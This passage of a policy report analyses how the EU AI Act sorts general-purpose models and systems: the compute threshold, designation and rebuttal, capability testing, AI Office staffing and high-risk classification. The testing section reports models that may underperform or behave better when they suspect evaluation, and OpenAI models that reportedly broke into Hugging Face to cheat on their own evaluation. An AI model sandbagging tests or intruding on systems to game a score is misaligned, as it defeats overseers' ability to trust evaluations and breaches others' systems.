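The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. Under Article 51, it must update the threshold, and add benchmarks or other indicators, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission had no such power over the gene-editing exemption.

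France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, and even a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would exclude both. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the label. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and wanted to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

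By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold, even though experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules. A company that plans a training run a year ahead wants to know whether its model will exceed the threshold. The amending regulation that the EU adopted in May 2026 didn't change Article 51, and the article was still the same in a copy of the text from mid-November. So the EU threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2026.

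How far to raise the threshold is harder to decide than it was in 2025. Moving to 10^26 would match the American and Korean laws. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a compute figure, only Grok-3 and (on a speculative estimate) Claude Opus 4 would remain, leaving the AI Office very few models to review. But Kaplan's disclosure means that a 10^26 threshold would also have excluded most of the Claude models of 2026, several of them far more capable than anything on Epoch's list. France and Germany would be moving the EU towards a threshold that Anthropic is asking American lawmakers to abandon.

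If the threshold wrongly includes a weak model, its provider has to complete an evaluation and some paperwork, and the AI Office can ignore the file. If it wrongly excludes a strong model, the provider has no duty to notify anyone, and officials may learn about the model only when something goes wrong. That favours keeping the first filter low, somewhere near 10^25, and using a second test to decide which of the fifty or more models above it should get staff time. A provider like Mistral would still have a fair complaint, because under Article 55 it has the same duties as OpenAI while it waits for the second test.

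## Adding or removing one model at a time: designation, rebuttal and testing

The compute threshold puts some weak models in the EU's heavier tier and may miss some strong ones. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out how the European Commission can correct either mistake for an individual model.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will qualify, so the deadline can pass before training ends. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law firm Steptoe's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate the total training compute before it starts a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

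When it notifies the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must substantiate this argument. If it doesn't do so well enough, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the heavier tier.

The timing makes that burden heavier. Suppose a company commits its chips in March to a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations that will finish in July. Its notification is due by the middle of March, and as Article 52 is worded, it must submit its arguments with the notification. The best evidence that a model is mediocre is its test results, which won't exist until July, so in March the company can offer only predictions based on smaller models. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, unlike the American encryption rules, which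 let most exporters proceed if they hear nothing for 30 days.

The article also doesn't set out how a model leaves the tier as it ages. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that qualified in 2023 may be unremarkable by 2026. But the text gives the right to request a reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated by decision, not to those whose models entered the tier through the compute presumption.

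### Designation

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who first met in the summer of 2026. DATUREX's *Recital 113*, a copy of an explanatory paragraph from the Act, describes the alerts as a way to ensure that the AI Office learns of models that may belong in the tier, alongside its own monitoring. An alert doesn't bind the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't.

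To designate a model, the Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account the seven criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter. The table applies these criteria to two invented models.

| Criterion | Small, capable coding model | Large, mediocre chatbot model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 100 billion | 400 billion |
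| (b) Quality or size of the data | 5 trillion tokens, many written by a stronger model | 6 trillion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy | 3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| (d) Types of input and output | Text and code | Text |
| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Close to the best at hacking tests, works alone for hours | Level of a good 2023 model, few tools |
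| (f) Reach in the EU market | 300 business users | 12,000 business users |
| (g) Registered end users | 20,000 | 3 million |

The annex gives no weights and no pass mark. The Commission makes an overall assessment, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* puts it.

The coding model looks unimportant on four of the seven criteria: its size, its compute and both measures of its user base. The case for designating it depends on criterion (e). The European Commission has said, in an answer about AI agents, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so it probably could designate the coding model. But the model has to be equivalent to the most advanced ones, and the provider could reply that its model is excellent at one thing and ordinary at everything else. The annex doesn't say whether skill at hacking alone is enough.

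The Commission would also have to find out about a model below the compute threshold. On a strict reading, a provider has to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below that threshold. But compute is the only criterion with a number the provider can check, and a company whose model used 3 × 10^24 FLOP can easily conclude that it has nothing to report. The Commission would then depend on the panel, its own monitoring, or the reporting channels for whistleblowers and downstream companies that the AI Office opened in the summer of 2026.

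The chatbot model is already in the tier because of its compute. Its provider can show that it does no better than models people have used for three years, which is a good argument because the Act is concerned with the most advanced models. Criterion (f) weakens this argument, because the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. That is about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. Even if the Commission accepted the rebuttal, it could consider designating the same model because of its market impact.

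Reach is reasonable to measure if regulators worry that thousands of firms will make the same mistake at once, as the Australian financial regulator feared, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a hospital. It is also easy to undercount, because open-weight models can spread without anyone registering. A model that a hundred thousand European firms had downloaded might have no registered users. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm, examined reach as a criterion in one of six studies it published in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

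The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. Downstream companies often build it, so the case for designating a model can get stronger after release without its provider doing anything.

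A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets. None of these procedures applied when the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by letter. However, the Commission's designation will probably take months when it has to rest on an overall assessment of seven criteria.

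### What the AI Office has done so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designations or successful rebuttals, or to have published the list. The number of notifications isn't public either. An official list would have prevented the confusion over whether 12 or 33 models exceed the threshold.

The AI Office has mostly been asking questions. Before it could compel anyone, it received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which are still its first choice. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported that, according to an official in March 2026, larger providers had hesitated to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

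The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. A week later, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies after a series of incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

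More detailed rules on designation will have to wait. The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, but an internal document listed this work among the tasks the Commission had de-prioritised for 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This is understandable for an office that had to write its procedures for investigations before August, but it means the maker of the small coding model can't work out in advance whether the Commission would designate the model.

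### Models that resemble one already assessed

The EU's Code of Practice offers a lighter route for some models inside the tier. The Code is voluntary, and providers can meet their duties by following it or show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the best-known company that hasn't.

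Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already come through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as hacking. In outline, the new model qualifies if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm
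- it scores no higher than the reference model on quick but up-to-date benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin
- the provider knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk

The provider then doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk. A company that has fully assessed its flagship model could use this route for a cheaper model trained on the flagship's answers, since the cheaper model will usually score lower on everything.

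The Code exempts a model because it resembles a reference model, much as the EU plans to do for gene-edited plants that could have come from ordinary breeding. The Code's criterion is better because it compares what the two models can do, whereas the plant rule counts edits. But the reference model is a much weaker basis for comparison than ordinary breeding, because people may have used it for only a year. If the provider misjudged the reference model, it will repeat the mistake with every model it compares to that one. A provider also has to know the reference model well, so it will normally use one of its own, and a firm building its first large model has nothing to compare it with.

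The route saves outside evaluators' time, but the model stays in the tier and the tier's other duties still apply. The provider makes the comparison itself, so the AI Office still has to decide which comparisons to check.

### What a capability test can show

Whether the Commission is designating the coding model or considering the chatbot provider's rebuttal, it needs evidence of what the model can do. To test hacking, evaluators typically build a practice network with deliberate flaws, give the model a command line and count how many machines it takes over. They can't test help with biological weapons as directly, so they may ask the model questions that specialists find hard, or compare how well novices with the model and novices with only a search engine do on a harmless laboratory task. The result is a success rate on stand-in tasks, with particular tools and a particular number of attempts.

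Testing a model with a set of written questions takes an afternoon, but testing it on a practice network or in a trial with human volunteers takes weeks or months, mostly of skilled people's time. If one thorough evaluation takes six people three months, as assumed earlier, and each is paid an invented €8,000 a month, it costs €144,000 in pay, plus computing time.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) at least gives the European Commission good access to models. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and everything the provider's employees can reach. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the provider doesn't learn the test questions.

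A test shows only the abilities that the evaluators managed to elicit. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of server in 5% of attempts. If the evaluators try ten times, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that they see no success and record that the model can't do it. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to 8%. A criminal can make a thousand attempts and use better instructions than the evaluators did.

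Success in a properly run test is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but failure is weak evidence that it doesn't, so tests are more useful for adding models to the tier than for removing them. A rebuttal is most convincing when the model is far less capable than models people already use, because the evaluators would have had to miss a great deal to be wrong. Mistral could probably make that case for Mistral Large, but a provider could not make it for a model just below the frontier.

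The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would or do worse on purpose, though suspecting a test is not the same as hiding an ability. Evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether the model has done either.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. According to Stan, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so to cheat on their own evaluation. A score obtained that way would have overstated their ability at the assigned task, although the break-in was better evidence of dangerous ability than most tests produce.

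Most of the tests that reach the Commission will be the providers' own. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. This would help officials compare reports, but not check whether they are true. Three civil society groups made a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarised in the same newsletter. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

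One way to verify them is to work inside the laboratories. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams there, and the AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Embedding teams would require staff, but they could see tests that a company ran and didn't report.

### How many cases the office can carry

Two units of the AI Office handle this work, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. Together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across both during 2027. The 36 people in Stan's report would be about half of the 71.

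The AI Office finds it hard to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that applications for its lead scientific adviser had closed in December 2024, and the office announced the appointment only in July 2026. The office can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate models. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own staff. The Commission must also consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in the previous 12 months, and many of the best evaluators have probably worked for AI labs.

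If the 36 people spend half their time on individual models and the rest on incidents, guidelines, meetings and compliance dialogues, they have roughly 216 person-months a year for individual models. The other figures below are guesses, except for 50, which is about the number of models now over the threshold.

| Task | Cases a year | Person-months per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a notification | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
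| Deciding a contested rebuttal or a designation | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Answering a request for reassessment | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Thorough evaluation | 8 | 18 | 144 |

This comes to 215 person-months, which would take up all of the office's staff time. The estimate includes six person-months for a contested decision because the provider may challenge it in court, and a court can reject a decision over the agency's reasoning, as an American judge did with the gene-editing exemptions. If half of the new posts go to the unit for advanced models, the office could manage about 14 thorough evaluations a year instead of eight. Christoph mentions that the group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, which would allow many more evaluations.

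Eight evaluations a year isn't enough to test even one model from each of the 12 developers on Epoch's list. Rebuttals could also use up the time for those eight. If the providers of 30 weak models each filed a serious rebuttal, deciding the rebuttals would take 180 person-months. After also reading its notifications, the office would have 11 person-months left, less than one thorough evaluation takes.

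## The EU list of high-risk uses and systems that can do anything

Regulators sort models by training compute and designation. For the systems that companies build on those models, the EU has a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act. The list suits a program with one use, but a chatbot can serve most of the uses on it. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a way to decide when a chatbot's provider counts as having intended those uses. Trade groups replied that the proposal would make nearly every general-purpose system high-risk.

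### Eight areas

Annex III covers eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use and no exception applies, even if nobody uses it that way. The table pairs a listed use from each area with a similar use that normally is not subject to the heavy duties. Most pairs come from the draft guidelines, and a few from the annex itself.

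| Area | High-risk | Normally not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Picking a person out of a crowd by their face | Checking that the person unlocking a phone is its owner |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component of a power network | A reporting tool with no safety function |
| Education and training | Grading university students | Grading learners in a language app that leads to no qualification |
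| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Scheduling their interviews |
| Essential services | Scoring a person for a mortgage | Detecting payment fraud |
| Law enforcement | Predicting whether a particular person will be a victim of crime | Predicting whether there will be crime in a particular place |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials assess an asylum claim | Verifying travel documents |
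| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge interpret the law | Organising the logistics of a political campaign |

The list's entries are fairly narrow. On credit, for example, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission would count bank accounts, mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not share purchases, premium credit cards or loans for leisure. A bank can use this to work out which of its credit-scoring programs are on the list.

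None of the eight areas covers writing malicious code, so a criminal's ransomware program would not be high-risk under Annex III. The Act deals with that danger mainly through the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider.

The Commission reviews the list every year and can change it by delegated act. It can add a use if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove one if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. This is much quicker than changing the exemption for gene-edited plants, which always needed a new law. But the Commission can't add a ninth area by itself. A companion chatbot for lonely people seems to fit none of the eight, so adding it would probably take an act of the European Parliament and the member states.

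### Four exceptions, and one rule that overrides them

Some software in a listed area does only clerical work. Article 6(3) exempts it if it doesn't materially influence a decision about people and meets any one of these conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting the information in CVs into a standard format
- it improves work that a person has already finished, for example by finding errors in it
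- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement (it might flag a recruiter who has suddenly become much stricter)
- it prepares material for an assessment that a person then makes, for example by collecting the relevant documents

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. A program that ranks job applicants does this, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes every decision. The profiling rule works much like the override in Part 3 of the Australian gene technology schedule.

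A small change can move a program across the boundary. A program that copies each applicant's employment dates into a spreadsheet performs a procedural task. If the software company adds a column for "years of relevant experience", the program has to judge which jobs were relevant, and recruiters can rank applicants by sorting that column.

Companies also can't avoid the list by splitting a task between several programs. Suppose one AI agent extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job advertisement and a third drafts a shortlist. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission would assess the three together because their joint output shapes the decision. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the maker of a harmless component could then take on heavy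 duties because of what another company did with it. This objection is reasonable if the maker didn't know about the shortlist, but much less so if one company sells all three agents as a package.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must write down their reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. According to Steptoe, the 2026 amendments to the Act kept the registration requirement but simplified the information providers submit. The database should at least give officials a list from which to choose cases to check, as the annual reports on encryption products do.

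### Paragraph 12

A provider that sells a CV scanner makes its intended purpose clear, while one that sells "an assistant for anything" declares no specific purpose. The second provider could offer its assistant to personnel departments across Europe and still claim that it never intended it as a hiring tool. The European Commission addresses this problem in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines.

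To apply the paragraph, an official collects everything the provider has written about the system, including the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents, and checks whether these present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If they do, and if they don't consistently limit the system or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

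A provider can't avoid this result with a disclaimer that its marketing contradicts. If the terms of service forbid using the system for hiring decisions but the website shows a manager using it to compare candidates, the website takes precedence. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

DLA Piper reads this as, in effect, a presumption against broadly marketed systems. It thinks the way to avoid that presumption "may set a high bar", since many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the national authorities that enforce the rules on high-risk systems will probably start from the Commission's reading.

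Paragraph 12 could make ChatGPT high-risk, but it wouldn't apply to the GPT models inside it.

### Three products

Suppose a laboratory sells a chatbot as "your assistant for any task". Its terms of service prohibit high-risk uses, but its website includes a page on choosing the best job applicant. The chatbot is high-risk because the materials present it as broadly applicable and the page contradicts the prohibition, which therefore doesn't exclude that use. Deleting the page wouldn't be enough on its own to change this, because a single clause in the terms doesn't set a clear limit across all the materials.

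The laboratory would then have to manage the chatbot's risks, check the quality of its data, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. These rules were designed for products with a narrow purpose, so they would be awkward to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. An evaluator can test a CV scanner on old job applications, but testing the chatbot would also require exam papers, credit files and asylum claims, because the laboratory hasn't excluded any of those uses.

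Now suppose the laboratory excludes the Annex III uses by name in all its materials, trains the chatbot to decline requests to rank applicants or grade exams, and closes the accounts of companies that keep trying. The chatbot is no longer high-risk, even though a few users will get round the restrictions, because the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose.

Paragraph 12 may require less than this. It concerns how the provider describes the limits, and a disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the provider's presentation promotes the excluded use. A laboratory might therefore qualify by revising its documents without changing the chatbot. That would be close to the position EU governments took in December 2022, under which usage policies would have determined whether a system was high-risk.

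A software company might also build a CV-screening tool on the laboratory's model. The tool ranks applicants, so it is high-risk whatever the laboratory has said about its chatbot, and the software company is the provider that has to comply. The recipe app built on the same model isn't high-risk, provided the start-up presents it only as a recipe app.

In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high risk AI systems* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small developers, accepts the approach of paragraph 12. It asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow product doesn't become high-risk because the model inside it could do more, and to explain how a small firm should document its product's limits. That confirmation would remove the University of Sydney's worry about the Australian plan, that every product might be given the same status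 as its model.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer with 30 staff might use the laboratory's chatbot to rank applicants. If the laboratory has properly excluded hiring as a use, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to complete a conformity assessment. If the laboratory hasn't excluded hiring, the chatbot was already high-risk for that use, so the employer hasn't changed its purpose and has only the lighter duties of a deployer.

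Paragraph 12 therefore largely determines whether the duties fall on one laboratory or on each of its customers. A regulator with few staff would much rather supervise the laboratory. Thousands of small employers could be using the chatbot for hiring without knowing that they have become providers, and no authority is likely to find more than a few of them. But the employer knows which jobs it is filling and can check the results, which the laboratory usually can't.

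When duties move under Article 25, the company that first sold the system stops being the provider of that version but must help the new provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires it to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So a laboratory that excludes hiring avoids both the high-risk duties and the duty to help any firm that adapts the chatbot for hiring anyway. This gives laboratories a good reason to exclude uses, but it leaves the new provider to complete a conformity assessment on a product whose inner workings it can't inspect.

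According to Steptoe, the amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for checking systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If the big laboratories' chatbots were classified as high-risk, the AI Office would receive their files, though it already has too few people to evaluate the models. There are few such laboratories, perhaps a dozen or two. National authorities would mostly be responsible for the many firms that put an "ask me anything" page on top of somebody else's model.

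### The industry's objection

The Commission closed its consultation on the draft guidelines on 23 July 2026. The next day, Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the guidelines would extend to general-purpose AI.

In its response, BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the trade group claimed that paragraph 12 and two others "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". Its argument has three steps:

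1. A general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes, so high-risk uses are always feasible and foreseeable.
2. No provider can technically prevent every one of them.
3. Every such system is therefore high-risk, and a test of intended purpose has become a test of capability.

The Australian principles had the same problem. If the steps of this argument are correct, the EU list would sort general-purpose systems no better than those principles would have.

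The second step is true, but the third doesn't follow from it. Under paragraph 12, a provider avoids the high-risk classification by consistently limiting or excluding high-risk uses, and the Commission doesn't require it to prevent every such use. BSA also asks the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. That would leave the main rule in place, because the sentence before it already makes any broadly presented system high-risk unless its provider limits it. The deletion might even widen the rule, since the deleted words are the only ones that connect it to what the system can do.

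BSA's other proposal would change much more. The group wants the Commission to accept that a system isn't high-risk if its provider presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Every chatbot fits that description. The laboratory in the example could keep its unrestricted chatbot out of the high-risk category, without removing the page on job applicants, by adding that it hadn't designed the product specifically for hiring. The proposal is a response to the objection that paragraph 12 includes every general-purpose system, but it would exclude them all.

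The group has a stronger argument that Article 25 already covers these cases. It says a customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk task always changes the system's purpose and should be the one responsible. That holds if the claim that a system can do "anything" doesn't include hiring. But a customer who bought the product because the seller's website recommended it for hiring could fairly reply that hiring was always one of its purposes.

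The group also asked for examples of contract terms and documents that would count as consistent limits. The Commission should answer this request, because the whole paragraph depends on the word "consistently" and gives no examples of what it means.

### Whether a provider can fence off a use

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas calls the industry's reading of paragraph 12 a straw man. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, the body of outside experts that advises the Commission. He argues that a provider can comply with the rules for the high-risk parts of its product, treat the whole product as high-risk, or build a version that excludes the high-risk uses, but it can't sell an unrestricted product without meeting the high-risk duties.

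He cites ChatGPT as evidence that providers can restrict their models. Its provider trained it to refuse to explain how to make bombs or biological weapons, although its training data contained enough information to do so. This fairly answers the claim that providers can't constrain their models at all. But he overstates it when he writes that nobody can get such instructions out of the chatbot, since people sometimes get past safeguards.

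Hiring is also harder to block than bomb-making. A request for a bomb recipe is usually recognisable from its words, and few people have an innocent reason to ask for one. Someone who asks which of two CVs better fits a job advertisement may be a recruiter or an applicant choosing between two drafts of their own, and the chatbot can't tell which from the request.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 50,000 of them (0.5%) are high-risk uses. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 45,000 high-risk conversations and misses 5,000. It also blocks 99,500 that are not high-risk, which is about two in three of all the conversations it blocks. The provider can loosen the filter to block fewer of these, but it will then miss more high-risk uses.

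Providers have other tools besides filters. A recruiter who uploads 500 CVs against one advertisement leaves an obvious pattern, and a provider can identify business customers through their contracts and accounts. A laboratory can also sell a separate recruitment edition that meets the high-risk rules and set its ordinary chatbot to refuse the work. These measures would miss a small café owner who pastes in six CVs, but they should catch many of the companies that screen applicants in bulk, where a biased system affects far more people. So Dantas seems right that a provider can enforce an exclusion well enough to matter, though BSA is right that it can't do so completely.

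The guidelines would be clearer if the Commission set a standard between those two. The EU already has a precedent. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's amendments, a system not intended to produce such images falls under the ban only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably. The provider must also be able to correct misuse that people report. A similar test in paragraph 12 would make officials look at what a chatbot does as well as how its provider advertises it. It would also take longer to apply, because officials would have to test the safeguards.

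### Open weights and the one-third rule

None of these restrictions works once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune away its refusals and the developer has no accounts to close. Dantas noted that the Act does not specify whether open-weight models should be treated differently, and he put off answering the question himself.

Paragraph 12 applies only once somebody adds an interface to the weights. A volunteer group might publish a free program for chatting with an open-weight model on one's own computer, and describe the program as good for "anything". The Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk ones. Read literally, paragraph 12 would make the volunteers providers of a high-risk system, and they would lose the exemption.

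Volunteers who publish open programs could avoid the high-risk classification by consistently excluding high-risk uses in their documents. If the Commission required only that, the exclusion would be easy to write and would stop nobody. If it required effective safeguards, almost no open program could qualify. A sensible compromise might apply the stricter standard to whoever runs the program for other people, since a company that hosts an open-weight chatbot for its customers can filter and monitor it like any other provider.

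Article 25 deals with systems, but someone who modifies a *model* may also become a model provider under a separate test. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a rule of thumb that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. If the original poses systemic risk, the company takes on the heavier duties too.

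Very few companies will reach that level. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model on 50 million words or word fragments uses 6 × 405 billion × 50 million operations, or about 1.2 × 10^20. It would need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to become a model provider.

The one-third rule is a useful filter because it spares thousands of small firms from writing documentation for models they barely changed. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. A company that fine-tunes Llama to rank applicants isn't a model provider, but it still provides a high-risk system under Annex III. If the same company fine-tunes Llama to break into computers, neither Annex III nor the one-third rule applies.

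### What is settled and when it applies

The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. As of early December it doesn't appear to have done so, and paragraph 12 still reads as it did in the May draft. BSA was still campaigning against that wording in September.

Regulation 2026/1744, the amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The European Parliament's researchers noted in October that the first of these standards, on quality management, had just come out and that the rest were unfinished.

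The Act also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. The European Commission's draft sets that date at 2 August 2026. BSA wants it moved to 2 December 2027 to match the postponement, which would exempt systems launched in the 16 months between. A CV scanner could run unchanged for years and stay exempt. A chatbot probably couldn't, because laboratories replace the model inside it several times a year, though the Commission would still have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

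## Exemption lists and positive lists compared, with a worked example

Anyone who writes a list of AI models must also decide how the law treats models that aren't on it. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, describe two starting points. Under one, an activity is allowed without permission but subject to rules, as in much workplace safety law. Under the other, it is prohibited unless authorised or exempted, as with many financial services. An exemption list takes the second approach. A positive list is more permissive than either, because unlisted items carry no special duties.

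The choice between an exemption list and a positive list matters mainly for models that officials did not foresee. If they foresee a harmless model, they can exempt it under one or leave it off the other, and the result for its developer is the same.

### The cost of being wrong about a new model

Suppose a developer releases a new kind of model that neither list mentions. Three quantities matter:

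- C, the cost of regulating it, including whatever its users lose
- r, the chance that it is dangerous
- H, the harm that regulating a dangerous one would prevent

Under an exemption list, society pays C for every new kind, dangerous or not. Under a positive list it pays nothing for the harmless ones and suffers H for each dangerous one, which averages out at r × H. Regulating by default is therefore cheaper when C is less than r × H, or:

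r > C/H

If C is $1 million and H is $1 billion, the break-even chance is 0.1%. With 1,000 new kinds, an exemption list would cost $1 billion. A positive list would cost the same if exactly one of the thousand were dangerous, and $5 billion if five were. The figures are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| C | H | Regulate by default if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
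| $1 million | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $100,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 million | $10 million | 1 in 10 |
| $1 million | $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

A biased screening tool whose victims can sue might cause $10 million in harm, while an epidemic might cause $100 billion. People who disagree about the lists may be thinking of different harms.

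C is usually larger than the cost of the paperwork. If a start-up abandons a model that would have been worth $20 million to its users, C is at least $20 million and the break-even chance rises to 2%. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that when the law is expensive to learn, people may give up a legal activity that they would gain little from. H is smaller than the total harm if regulation prevents only some of it. If reviewers miss three dangerous models in four, H for a $1 billion harm is only $250 million, and the break-even chance is 0.4% when C is $1 million.

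Nobody knows r. Officials could estimate it by testing a random sample of unlisted models, but to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to test about 3,000 and find no dangerous ones. At 20 thorough reviews a year, that would take 150 years. No major framework has specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms either, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Supporters of either list are therefore relying on judgement when they say that dangerous surprises are common or rare.

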